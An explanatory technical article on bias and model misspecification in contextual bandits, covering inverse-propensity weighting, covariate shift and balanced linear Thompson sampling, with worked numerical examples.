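# Balancing and randomised assignment as remedies for bias and misspecification in contextual bandits

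## How can a contextual bandit be misled by its own data?

A contextual bandit is a problem of repeated choice under uncertainty. Cases arrive one at a time, each with observable features called the context. For each case, a learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and then sees a reward for that arm. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines has to find out which one pays best while paying to play. News sites, advertisers, online schools and health apps all face problems of this form. In each, the learner relies on data shaped by its own earlier choices, which can distort what it learns.

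Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, describe a panel on Yahoo's front page that featured one article from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. The arms were the articles, and the context was the visitor's gender, age group, location and past behaviour on Yahoo's sites. The reward was 1 for a click and 0 for no click, so an article's expected reward for a given visitor was the probability that the visitor would click on it. The data do not show whether the visitor would have clicked on an article that the page did not feature.

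The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost over time against always choosing the best arm. Over T cases it is

R(T) = E[ Σₜ ( rₜ(aₜ*) − rₜ(aₜ) ) ],

where aₜ is the arm that the learner chose for case t, aₜ* is the arm with the highest expected reward for that context, and rₜ(a) is the reward that arm a would bring. Low regret requires a mixture of exploitation (choosing the arm that looks best) and exploration (trying arms that look worse, in case the estimates are wrong).

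With only a few possible contexts, the learner could treat each as a separate problem. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows that the regret bound for this approach grows with the square root of the number of contexts, which makes it impractical when a context is a long list of features. Practical methods therefore fit a reward model, a function that predicts an arm's reward from the context, so that one visitor's click informs the prediction for another. Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits*, point out that because the same context seldom returns, a pull is useful almost entirely for what the model infers from it about other contexts, which makes the learner's performance sensitive to how it fits the model.

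### From the record to a choice

The simplest common method fits a separate linear model to each arm. Take all past cases in which the learner chose arm a, and stack their contexts as the rows of a matrix Xₐ and their rewards in a vector rₐ. Ridge regression estimates the arm's coefficients as

θ̂ₐ = (XₐᵀXₐ + λI)⁻¹ Xₐᵀrₐ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the analyst sets. The predicted reward at context x is then xᵀθ̂ₐ, a weighted sum of the features. These coefficients minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. The penalty is needed because XₐᵀXₐ has no inverse while an arm has fewer observations than features, as every new arm does. As the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows, it shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which adds some bias and reduces variance. With a fixed λ and plenty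 of varied data this particular bias fades, and it plays little part in what follows.

The learner also needs to know how far to trust each prediction. The standard deviation that it attaches to the prediction for arm a at context x is proportional to √(xᵀ(XₐᵀXₐ + λI)⁻¹x). This number is small where the arm already has many observations with similar contexts and large where it has few. Two well-known algorithms use it differently:

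- LinUCB (linear upper confidence bound), which Li and colleagues introduced, adds a fixed multiple α of the standard deviation to each prediction and picks the arm with the highest total.
- LinTS (linear Thompson sampling) draws a random value for each arm from a normal distribution with the predicted mean and standard deviation, and picks the arm with the highest draw.

*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gave the first regret guarantees for a contextual version of Thompson sampling. In their version, all arms share one coefficient vector, whereas Dimakopoulou and colleagues fit a separate vector for each arm.

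Suppose that for a certain visitor the model predicts a click rate of 5% for article A, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and 4% for article B, with a standard deviation of three. With α = 1, LinUCB scores A at 6% and B at 7%, so it features B. It would do the same for every identical visitor until new data changed the scores. LinTS features B with a probability of about 38%, and A otherwise.

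That 38% is B's propensity. An arm's propensity is the probability that the learner chooses it, given the context and the history so far. Under LinUCB, every propensity is 0 or 1 unless arms tie. The stored record of contexts, chosen arms and rewards is called logged data. Slivkins stresses that the log should also include the chosen arm's propensity, because later corrections depend on it.

A reward model is well specified if some setting of its parameters equals the true expected reward at every context, and misspecified (or "unrealizable") if no setting does. Agrawal and Goyal assume a well-specified linear model, an assumption called realizability, which they describe as standard in the literature. The assumption restricts only the average reward, so the rewards themselves need not follow a normal distribution, even though the algorithm's formulas are based on a normal model. It also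 allows curved relationships, since the analyst can enter the square of a measurement as another feature, but the analyst has to know which features to enter. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) states that many contextual bandits in practice use misspecified reward models, partly because the process that generates rewards is rarely known. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the behaviour of Thompson sampling under a wrong model as still poorly understood, in contrast to the well-developed theory for correct models.

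The standard deviation above does not protect against this. In the form used by both Li and colleagues and Agrawal and Goyal, it depends on past contexts and constants, not on the observed rewards, so an arm whose model fits terribly gets the same width as one whose model fits perfectly. In *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits*, Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2017) warn that methods that assume their model's form is correct may underestimate their uncertainty and so exploit too early.

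### Three sources of bias

Discussions of biased bandit data often run together three problems with different causes.

**Unrepresentative early contexts.** In an example from Dimakopoulou and colleagues, the people who sign up first for an online course may differ from those who enrol later. Even if the bandit assigns teaching methods at random, its early data show only how well each method works for early adopters.

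**Selective assignment of arms.** The learner itself causes this problem by choosing which arm to show. Li and colleagues remark that a teenage boy is much more likely to want an article about iPods than one about retirement plans. Once the learner has picked up this pattern, it features the iPod article mainly for young visitors, so the data on that article include few older visitors, even though many visited the site. Each observation is still accurate. The learner chose on the basis of features that it also recorded, so among visitors with identical features, those who saw the article do not differ systematically from those who did not. The selection changes only which contexts have the most influence on the fit.

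**The reward model can be too simple to capture the true rewards.** A straight line fitted to a curve is wrong at almost every context, even with millions of representative observations. If the data are representative, this only limits how accurate the predictions can be. Skewed data makes the problem worse, because the skew determines where the line fits well and where it fits badly.

Dimakopoulou and colleagues built a small simulation in which all three can occur together. The context consists of two features, x₁ and x₂, usually drawn from independent standard normal distributions. The expected reward is ½(x₁+1)² + ½(x₂+1)² for arm 0, 1 for arm 1, and 2 minus arm 0's expected reward for arm 2. But the learner starts with 50 cases in which both features lie between −1.15 and −0.85, each assigned to an arm at random with equal probability. In that region, the expected rewards of arms 0,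 1 and 2 are about 0, 1 and 2. Over the whole population, they average 2, 1 and 0. The starting data, though accurate and evenly assigned, therefore rank the arms in the reverse of their population order.

When ordinary contexts then begin to arrive, the learner sends most of them to arm 2 and, where arm 2 does worse than expected, some to arm 1. These pulls improve the estimates for arms 1 and 2. The estimate for arm 0 stays low because only pulls of arm 0 can change it, and the low estimate makes those pulls rare. In the simulation, LinUCB's computed uncertainty about arm 0 was too small to outweigh the low estimate, so the algorithm went a long time without pulling that arm. LinTS sent a few contexts to arm 0 by chance, but with a linear reward model they were too few to correct the error quickly.

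Overestimates do not persist like this, because the learner pulls an overrated arm and its poor rewards bring the estimate down. The same asymmetry exists in bandits without contexts, where bad luck in the first few pulls can lead the learner to neglect a good arm. Contexts make the problem worse because the model carries an error learned in one region into regions where the learner has never tried the arm. The narrow starting range also hides the fault in a linear model, because the curve for arm 0 is practically flat between −1.15 and −0.85 and a flat line fits it very well. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes the general point that a wrong model is more likely to look well specified over a narrow range.

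### When the harm passes and when it lasts

The long-run effect of a skewed sample depends mostly on whether the reward model is well specified. Suppose that an arm's true expected reward is x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best linear approximation over all contexts, measured by mean squared error, is the flat line 1/3. If the learner gives this arm only to cases with x between 0 and 1, the best line for those cases is x − 1/6. For cases between −1 and 0, it is −x − 1/6. Collecting more data from cases between 0 and 1 brings the fit closer to x − 1/6, not to 1/3. At x = −1, that line predicts a reward of about −1.17, but the true expected reward is 1.

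If the model includes x² as a feature, all three samples lead to the same answer, apart from noise, because any three distinct values of x determine the right curve. *Models as Approximations I* states as a proposition that, for a given true response function, the coefficients of the best linear fit depend on the distribution of the contexts if and only if that function is nonlinear.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, proved a corresponding result for kernel ridge regression, a family of models ranging from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the sample grows, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the contexts in the training data. If the model class contains the true function, the fit converges to that function whatever the weights. Flexible models are therefore less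 affected by skew in the training contexts, but only to the extent that they can approximate the true function closely.

Even a well-specified model pays for skewed data while samples are small. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out the price. They showed that for a well-specified parametric model, ordinary unweighted fitting is optimal up to a constant factor, with an excess prediction error of the order of

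Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here n is the number of observations, Tr is the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and I_S and I_T measure how much information an observation gives about the parameters when its context comes from the training data or the target population, respectively. For a straight-line model in one feature, with a standard normal population and training contexts confined to the band from −1.15 to −0.85, the trace is about 268, compared with 2 for representative contexts. By this measure, the learner needs about 130 times as many observations for the same accuracy. The error still shrinks to zero as n grows, so the harm is temporary. Ge and colleagues found that under misspecification, unweighted fitting is no longer optimal, and a weighted fit is optimal in certain worst cases.

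These theorems assume independent observations from a fixed distribution of contexts, so they only partly apply to bandits. A bandit that stops pulling an arm also stops collecting the varied data that would correct its estimate of that arm, so even a well-specified model can stay wrong for a long time. If the model is misspecified, the line that the fit approaches can also change, because it depends on which contexts receive the arm, and the learner uses its fitted line to choose those contexts.

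Researchers have proposed two remedies, which a learner can use separately or together. Balancing reweights each of an arm's observations by the inverse of its propensity, so that together they resemble the whole population of contexts. Randomised assignment draws the arm with known probabilities, as Thompson sampling does, so that an arm with a low estimate still receives some pulls across a range of contexts.

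## What does weighting by inverse propensity correct?

Inverse-propensity weighting, the most common form of balancing, removes the influence of the learner's own choices on the fitted model. Suppose a news site had a 10% chance of showing an older visitor an article about the iPod, and did show it. The weighting counts that visitor's response ten times, because on average nine similar visitors saw something else for each one who saw the article. It does not correct an overly simple model or any skew in the arriving contexts.

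### How the propensity cancels

Take a single arm, and leave out the ridge penalty, whose effect fades as data accumulate. Let zₜ be 1 if the learner chose this arm for case t and 0 otherwise. Let rₜ be the reward that the arm would bring in case t, which the learner sees only if zₜ = 1. Write pₜ(x) for the arm's propensity at context x and μ(x) for its true expected reward there. Least squares picks the coefficients θ at which the derivative of the summed squared errors is zero:

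Σₜ zₜ xₜ (rₜ − xₜᵀθ) = 0.

Cases that went to other arms contribute nothing to this sum. With plenty of data, the solution depends on the expected value of each term. Holding the context and the history fixed, that value is

E[ zₜ xₜ (rₜ − xₜᵀθ) | xₜ, history ]

= E[ zₜ | xₜ, history ] · xₜ ( E[ rₜ | xₜ ] − xₜᵀθ )

= pₜ(xₜ) · xₜ ( μ(xₜ) − xₜᵀθ ).

The second line splits one expectation into a product. This step is valid because, given the context and the history, the learner's choice carries no information about the reward that the arm would bring. It would fail if, say, an editor sometimes overruled the algorithm on the basis of something that the log does not contain. The third line only substitutes the definitions of pₜ and μ. Averaging over the contexts that arrive then gives

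E[ pₜ(x) · x ( μ(x) − xᵀθ ) ].

The propensity still multiplies the model's error at each context. Errors count more where the learner chose the arm often than where it seldom did, so the solution changes with the assignment rule.

Now divide each term of the original equation by its propensity. The context and the history fix the value of pₜ(xₜ), so it acts as a constant inside the conditional expectation:

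E[ (zₜ / pₜ(xₜ)) · xₜ (rₜ − xₜᵀθ) | xₜ, history ]

= ( pₜ(xₜ) / pₜ(xₜ) ) · xₜ ( μ(xₜ) − xₜᵀθ )

= xₜ ( μ(xₜ) − xₜᵀθ ).

Averaging over contexts and setting the result to zero gives

E[ x ( μ(x) − xᵀθ ) ] = 0, with the solution θ* = E[ xxᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ x μ(x) ].

The assignment rule no longer appears in the equation, which is now the condition for minimising the mean squared error, E[(μ(x) − xᵀθ)²], over the whole population of contexts. The weighted fit therefore approaches the best linear approximation to μ. Weighting does not make μ linear, so if the true rewards follow a curve, θ* still describes a straight line through it.

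If the model is well specified, μ(x) − xᵀθ is zero at every context when θ equals the true coefficients. Both equations then have the same solution, whatever the propensities.

The propensities may change from case to case, as they do in any bandit that learns. At θ*, each weighted term has an expected value of zero given everything that happened before it. Such terms form a martingale difference sequence, and their average tends to zero under mild conditions even though later choices depend on earlier rewards. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* uses this property to show that the weighted estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to θ* as data accumulate. Valid confidence intervals need further conditions. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) applies the same weighted formula to games in which the players' actions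 jointly determine the reward, and also obtains consistency when the linear model is wrong by a bounded amount.

Consistency is weaker than unbiasedness. The weighted equation is unbiased at any sample size, but solving it means multiplying the inverse of a random matrix by a random vector. In small samples, the expected value of that product generally differs from θ*.

### A worked example

Suppose that 3,000 cases arrive, 1,000 at each of the contexts 0, 1 and 2. An arm's true expected rewards there are 0, 1 and 4. The learner chooses the arm with propensities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and fits a straight line with an intercept. Leaving out noise, the two methods give these predictions:

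| Context | True reward | Propensity | Observations | Weight of each | Direct regression | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 800 | 1.25 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 800 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2.77 | 3.67 |

Direct regression, which fits the model without weights, finds the line −2/13 + (19/13)x. Its errors, true reward minus prediction, are 2/13, −4/13 and 16/13. These errors sum to zero when multiplied by 8, 8 and 1, the relative numbers of observations, as the unweighted equation requires. The error at context 2 can be large because so few observations come from there. The weights bring each context's total to 1,000, and the line becomes −1/3 + 2x. At context 2, the prediction rises from 36/13 (2.77) to 11/3 (3.67). The estimate also becomes noisier, since 100 observations now carry a third of the total weight.

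Suppose the learner knows that a rival arm is worth 3.5 at context 2. The first arm is worth 4 there, so it is the right choice. Direct regression estimates its value at 2.77, which leads the learner to pick the rival, while the weighted fit estimates it at 3.67, which leads to the correct choice. If the rival is worth 3.8, the first arm is still better, but the learner picks the rival with either method. More data would not correct this for the weighted fit, because its estimate converges to 3.67.

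Weighting can also turn a right decision into a wrong one. Suppose the first arm is worth 1 at context 1 and a rival arm is worth 1.5. Direct regression predicts 1.31 for the first arm and correctly picks the rival, but the weighted fit predicts 1.67 and picks the first arm. To fit the curve better at context 2, the weighted line has to fit worse at contexts 0 and 1. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.54 to 0.22, but a bandit loses reward only when it picks the wrong arm, and a lower mean squared error does not guarantee fewer wrong picks.

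If the propensity at context 2 were zero, the arm would have observations only at contexts 0 and 1. Both methods would then fit the line y = x and predict 2 at context 2, half the true value. The derivation requires overlap, a positive propensity at every context, because weighting cannot make up for missing observations.

### What known propensities do and do not guarantee

In the paper that introduced balanced linear bandits, Dimakopoulou and colleagues make a stronger claim for weighting. They write that, because the learner knows its propensities, it can obtain "unbiased estimates of the reward function" for each range of contexts, even when the reward model is severely misspecified. This is wrong as a description of the fitted line. In the example, the propensities are exact, but the weighted line is still off by a third of a unit at contexts 0 and 2 and by two thirds at context 1, however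 many cases arrive.

The claim does hold for a different quantity, the arm's average reward in some range of contexts. The learner can estimate this without a reward model by dividing each observed reward in that range by its propensity, adding up the results, and dividing the sum by the number of cases that arrived there. At context 2, 100 rewards averaging 4 are each divided by 0.1, which gives a sum of 4,000. Dividing that by the 1,000 arrivals gives exactly 4.

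A reward model can take part without spoiling the result. For a range with n arrivals, take

(1/n) Σₜ [ f(xₜ) + (zₜ / pₜ(xₜ)) ( rₜ − f(xₜ) ) ],

where f is any prediction function fitted on other data. The first part is the model's prediction, and the second is a weighted average of its errors, which corrects it. At context 2, the weighted line predicts 3.67 and the correction adds 0.33. Starting from direct regression, the prediction is 2.77 and the correction is 1.23. Both come to 4. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because it is consistent if either the reward model or the propensities are right. Dimakopoulou and colleagues borrow the term from research on evaluating policies with historical data, where the aim is to estimate average differences in outcome. Their bandits, however, choose arms by the predictions of a weighted regression, which has no such correction step.

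If the model has an intercept, one component of the weighted equation is E[μ(x) − xᵀθ] = 0, so the weighted regression's average prediction over the whole population equals the average reward. In the example, both are 5/3, while the average prediction of direct regression is 17/13, or about 1.31. Adding a separate intercept for a range of contexts, such as visitors over 60, gives the same match within that range, but the line can still be wrong at every context in it. Adding more ranges also leaves fewer observations in each, which loses much of the benefit of sharing information through a model.

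In the longer version of the paper, released in 2017, Dimakopoulou and colleagues make the milder claim that the learner can obtain "more accurate value estimates" for each value of the context. With enough data, the estimates are more accurate on average over the population, but not at every context, as contexts 0 and 1 in the table show.

### When the fit needs weights

Weighting a bandit's data is a special case of importance weighting, the standard correction that statisticians developed for covariate shift. In covariate shift, the contexts in the training data follow a different distribution from those in the target population, but the expected outcome at any context is the same in both. The method weights each observation by the density ratio, which is the density of its context in the target population divided by its density in the training data.

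The observations of one arm fit this description, with the arm's own data as the training sample and all arriving cases as the target. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the weight for a sample that includes only some cases as the overall probability of inclusion divided by the probability of inclusion at the given context. In the three-context example, the arm receives 17 of every 30 cases, so the density ratios are 0.71, 0.71 and 5.67. These are the weights from the table multiplied by 17/30, a common factor that does not change the fitted line.

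Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters, need this correction only if they are misspecified. The theorem by Gogolashvili and colleagues extends that result to kernel ridge regression. In the three-context example, adding x² to the features would make the model well specified, and the weights would then only add noise.

Dimakopoulou and colleagues prove regret guarantees for their balanced algorithms under the assumption that the linear model is well specified. The weights then have no lasting bias to correct, so we cannot use the guarantees to explain why weighting would help when the model is misspecified.

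How much can an unweighted fit lose when the model is wrong? Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, measure misspecification by a number ε: some function in the model class is within ε of the true function at every context. Let C be the largest density ratio between the target and the training data. They prove that the squared error of the unweighted fit on the target population is at most of the order of

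C ε² + C log(|F|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of observations, |F| is the number of functions in the class and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. The second part shrinks as data accumulate, but the first does not. The class contains a function whose squared error is at most ε² on any population, yet the unweighted fit can end up with an error C times as large. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

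The proof that least squares can choose the wrong function for the target population uses a class of only two functions. The good function is off by ε = 0.1 everywhere. With C = 25, the bad function is exactly right on 96% of the training data and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 1/C, or 4%. Its mean squared error in training is therefore slightly below 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, which is the good function's error, so least squares prefers the bad function even with infinite data. If the target population consists entirely of contexts from the 4%, the bad function's mean squared error there is almost 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the good function.

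A bandit can produce this kind of training data by itself, because the density ratio grows at any context where the learner stops choosing the arm. With exact propensities and enough data, a weighted fit avoids the amplification across the whole population, because it minimises the population error and some available function has an error of at most ε². In the three-context example, the line 2x − 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so ε² is 0.25. The weighted fit's mean squared error is 0.22, within this bound, while the unweighted fit's is 0.54. Weighting does not protect a small group in the same way, so if a group makes up 4% of all contexts, the weighted fit can still select a function whose errors are concentrated on that group, for the same reason as before.

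Amortila and colleagues also propose disagreement-based regression, which needs neither weights nor knowledge of the target population. It compares functions in pairs and counts their squared errors only at contexts where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, which must be at least 3ε. In the two-function case, the threshold is 0.3. The two functions differ by only 0.1 on 96% of the training data, so the method ignores those contexts and compares the functions on the remaining 4%, where the good function has clearly lower error. With enough data, the method's error on the target is of the order of ε², with no factor C. Amortila and colleagues apply the method to reinforcement learning, in which actions also affect future states, and not to balanced bandits. It still needs training data at every relevant context and requires a search over pairs of functions.

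For flexible models, misspecification may only slow learning. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, study weighted kernel methods, including kernel ridge regression, when the true function is too rough to belong to the model class. In their setting, functions in the class can still come as close as desired to the true function on average, so the weighted fit converges to it. The speed depends on how rough the true function is and how often very large density ratios occur. This misspecification is milder than that of a straight line fitted to a curve, where some error remains however much data is collected.

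### Networks that fit all their training data

Weights matter because a limited model can reduce its errors in some contexts only by increasing them in others. This trade-off may not apply to a large neural network. If the network can fit every training observation exactly, the weighted sum of the errors is zero whatever the weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs for 1,000 passes through the data, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. By the end, that share had no clear relation to the weights. After a majority vote over nine training runs for each weighting, the differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test images on average. Runs that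 differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%. The vote removes some random variation from the first figure, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the weights had a large effect. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognise paraphrases.

Two common training choices restored part of the effect: an L2 penalty, which like the ridge penalty discourages large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that this is awkward for the analyst, because the strength of the correction then depends on the size of a penalty that has nothing to do with propensities.

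Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory. For a linear classifier that can separate the two classes perfectly, the usual loss functions have no minimum at any finite parameter values. Gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters, and only their direction settles down. That direction is the one with the widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the data points lie and not on their weights. After t steps, the distance to it is at most of the order of

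( log n + D + M ) / ( γ log t ),

where γ is the width of the gap, M bounds the weights, and D measures how far the weights are from those that favour the points closest to the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they change how fast training converges and not where it ends. Since log t grows very slowly, their influence can last through many steps. If no linear boundary separates the classes, part of the solution does depend permanently on the weights.

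Two recent papers study cases between these extremes. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In a simplified model with squared loss, they show that unweighted training learns the distinctions between common classes first, and that the delay for rare classes grows with the imbalance. Suitable weights equalise the speeds, but weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution.

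Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, examine a common shortcut, which is to keep a large network fixed and retrain only its last, linear layer. The number of parameters is then often smaller than the number of observations but of similar size. Weights still work here, but the usual inverse-frequency weights are too weak. For two classes with normally distributed features and squared loss, they derive the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates:

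(1 − m)/m + ( (1 − m)/m − 1 ) · δ / (2m − δ),

where m is the rare class's share of the data and δ is the number of features divided by the number of observations. With m = 0.2, inverse-frequency weighting gives the rare class a weight of 4. If there is one feature for every five observations, the formula gives 7. Once δ reaches 0.4, no finite weight can equalise the error rates. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the best weight likewise grew as the number of training images fell.

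These studies weight examples by class, while a bandit weights them according to the chance that a context received an arm. Stromberg and colleagues' formula also aims at equal error rates rather than the best average fit, so it does not apply directly to bandits. The argument about zero training error does apply. But rewards such as clicks are noisy, and when two visitors with identical features respond differently, no model can fit both responses, so the weights still have some influence. Such conflicts become rarer as the context becomes larger and more detailed, and a network's predictions then depend more on how long it is trained and which penalties it uses.

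### Why propensities do not correct skewed contexts

The derivation averaged over the contexts that arrive. If those contexts don't represent the population that the learner will eventually serve, the weighted fit approaches the best linear approximation for them, not for that population. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* rules this problem out by assuming that all contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

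A variation on the three-context example separates the two kinds of skew. The learner now chooses the arm with probability one half at every context, but contexts 0, 1 and 2 arrive in the proportions 8 : 8 : 1. Every weight is 2, so weighting does not change the fit. The arm's data have the same mix of contexts as before, and direct regression and the weighted fit both predict 2.77 at context 2. If the three contexts are equally common later, both methods will have the same error.

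The correction for this skew is the density ratio of the contexts themselves, q(x)/g(x), where q describes the target population and g the arrivals. Here it is 0.71 at contexts 0 and 1 and 5.67 at context 2, and applying it brings the prediction back to 3.67. If both skews are present, the full weight is

q(x) / ( g(x) · pₜ(x) ).

A learner that sets its own assignment rule knows or can compute pₜ, but it does not control who arrives. In *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) assume that the analyst has a sample of contexts from the target population, without outcomes, and uses it to estimate the density ratio. Errors in that estimate affect the regression coefficients. To limit this, they add a separate, flexible prediction of the outcome, which makes the coefficient estimates consistent if either the ratio estimate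 or the prediction is consistent. An online school might have such a sample in its enrolment records from earlier years, but a new service usually has nothing comparable.

One simulation by Dimakopoulou and colleagues starts with 50 cases from one small region. Even a known density ratio would not help at first, because the data contain nothing from outside that region. Inverse propensity weighting does not help at that stage either, because each starting case had a one-in-three chance of receiving each arm, so all have the same weight of 3.

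The weights begin to help once ordinary contexts arrive. Suppose the learner then chooses arm 0 with a probability of 2% each time. After 500 ordinary contexts, the arm has about 10 new observations alongside 17 old ones. In direct regression, the new observations make up 37% of the data. With exact propensities, each has a weight of 50, and together they carry about 91% of the total weight. The old observations carry only about 9% because the starting cases are 50 of the 550 contexts that have arrived. This correction works only if the learner chooses arm 0 in some ordinary contexts, and the estimate is unstable when it relies on ten noisy observations with such large weights.

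## How does balanced linear Thompson sampling work?

Balanced linear Thompson sampling (BLTS) chooses arms by random draws, as LinTS does, but fits each arm's reward model with inverse propensity weights. It therefore uses both remedies. Dimakopoulou and colleagues introduced it together with balanced linear UCB (BLUCB), which adds weights to LinUCB.

### One round of the algorithm

The analyst sets three numbers: the ridge penalty λ, a threshold γ between 0 and 1 for the propensities, and a multiplier α for the spread of the random draws, which is 1 by default. As long as some arm has no observations, the learner picks among all arms with equal probability. With three arms, this phase lasts 5.5 cases on average. Each later case, with context x, goes through four steps:

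1. For every arm a, the learner draws a coefficient vector θ̃ₐ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ₐ and covariance matrix α²V(θ̂ₐ).
2. It picks the arm with the highest value of xᵀθ̃ₐ and observes the reward.
3. For every observation of that arm so far, it computes the propensity p and the weight 1/max(γ, p).
4. It refits the model of that arm. The other arms keep their estimates.

The refit uses the formulas

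Bₐ = XₐᵀWₐXₐ + λI,

θ̂ₐ = Bₐ⁻¹XₐᵀWₐrₐ,

V(θ̂ₐ) = Bₐ⁻¹ · (rₐ − Xₐθ̂ₐ)ᵀWₐ(rₐ − Xₐθ̂ₐ),

where Wₐ is a diagonal matrix with the weights of the arm's observations. If every weight is 1, the first two lines are ordinary ridge regression.

The threshold γ clips the weights so that none exceeds 1/γ. Dimakopoulou and colleagues include it because propensities should approach 0 or 1 as the learner improves, which would otherwise make some weights very large. Clipping also weakens the correction. In the earlier example of an arm with 17 old observations and 10 new ones, the new ones had a propensity of 2% and carried 91% of the total weight. With γ = 0.1, each new observation has a weight of 10 instead of 50, and their combined share falls to about 66%.

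The last factor in the variance formula is a weighted sum of squared residuals, the differences between observed and predicted rewards. An arm whose line fits badly therefore gets wider draws. The original LinTS and LinUCB do not make this adjustment. The adjustment would not have helped arm 0 in the simulation with the narrow starting region, because a flat line fits that arm's starting data very well.

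Both versions of the paper define this factor as a sum, which cannot be right. For a model whose only feature is a constant, with n observations of weight 1, noise variance σ² and a negligible penalty, Bₐ is n and the sum is about nσ². The estimated variance is then about σ² however large n becomes, so the learner never stops exploring. The proof in the paper's appendix treats the factor as an average, which gives the usual σ²/n.

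### Simulated propensities

With two arms, the propensity under Thompson sampling can be calculated directly from the means and variances of the two normal distributions. With more arms, it is an integral without a simple formula, so Dimakopoulou and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They repeatedly draw a value for every arm at the given context and count how often each arm has the highest value.

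The draws need a posterior, meaning the learner's probability distribution for the coefficients given its data. For each repetition, Dimakopoulou and colleagues use the posterior from a randomly selected earlier period. The result is an estimate of the time-averaged propensity

p̄ₐ(x) = (1/t) Σₛ pₛ,ₐ(x),

where pₛ,ₐ(x) is the probability with which the learner would have chosen arm a at context x in period s. The derivation of the weighted fit used a different number, the probability in force when the learner made the choice.

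Averaging the propensities can reduce noise when the assignment rules do not depend on the data. Suppose that an arm's propensity at some context is 0.5 for 1,000 cases and then 0.1 for the next 1,000. The expected number of observations is 500 in the first period and 100 in the second. Exact weights of 2 and 10 bring each period's weighted total to 1,000. The averaged propensity is 0.3, which gives all 600 observations a weight of 3.33 and the same overall total of 2,000. The sum of the squared weights, which determines how much noise enters that total, falls from 12,000 to about 6,700.

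*Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) shows that such averaged weights give an unbiased estimate of a policy's value when several fixed policies collected the data and all contexts came from one distribution. According to *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (2020), this holds whether chance decides which policy handles each case or each policy handles a set number of cases. The average propensity only needs to be positive wherever the policy under evaluation would choose the arm. *Adaptive Budgeted Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (2026) explains that the variance is lower because the inverse of an average is never larger than the average of the inverses.

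A bandit breaks the condition that the policies are fixed, because each reward influences later propensities. With averaging, a reward can therefore influence its own weight. Suppose two cases with the same context arrive, and an arm's reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The arm's propensity is 0.5 for the first case. For the second, it rises to 0.9 after a reward of 1, falls to 0.1 after a reward of 0, and stays at 0.5 if the learner chose another arm. The estimate is the sum of each observed reward divided by its propensity, divided by two. Its expected value is 0.5, the true average reward, with exact propensities, but about 0.40 with averaged ones. A first reward of 1 gets a weight of 1/0.7, or 1.43, instead of 2, because it raised the arm's later propensity and therefore the average.

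So the argument that the weighted equation is unbiased at every sample size does not cover the simulated propensities. In a long record, a single reward has little influence on the average, so the error should fade if the contexts keep coming from one distribution and the averaged propensities stay well above zero. This property is weaker than unbiasedness at every sample size and needs its own proof.

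A change in the mix of contexts causes another error. In the example with 17 old and 10 new observations, the learner chose the arm with a probability of one third in the 50 starting cases and 2% in the 500 later ones, whatever the context. The averaged propensity is therefore the same at every context, about 4.8%, or 2% if the average excludes the starting batch. Averaged weights depend on an observation's context and not on when it arrived, so all 27 observations get equal weights and the new ones make up 37% of the total, as in direct regression. Dimakopoulou and colleagues attribute the success of BLTS in their simulation to the heavier weights on the few new observations of arm 0. Averaged propensities produce those heavier weights only if the arm's average propensity was lower at the new contexts than in the starting region.

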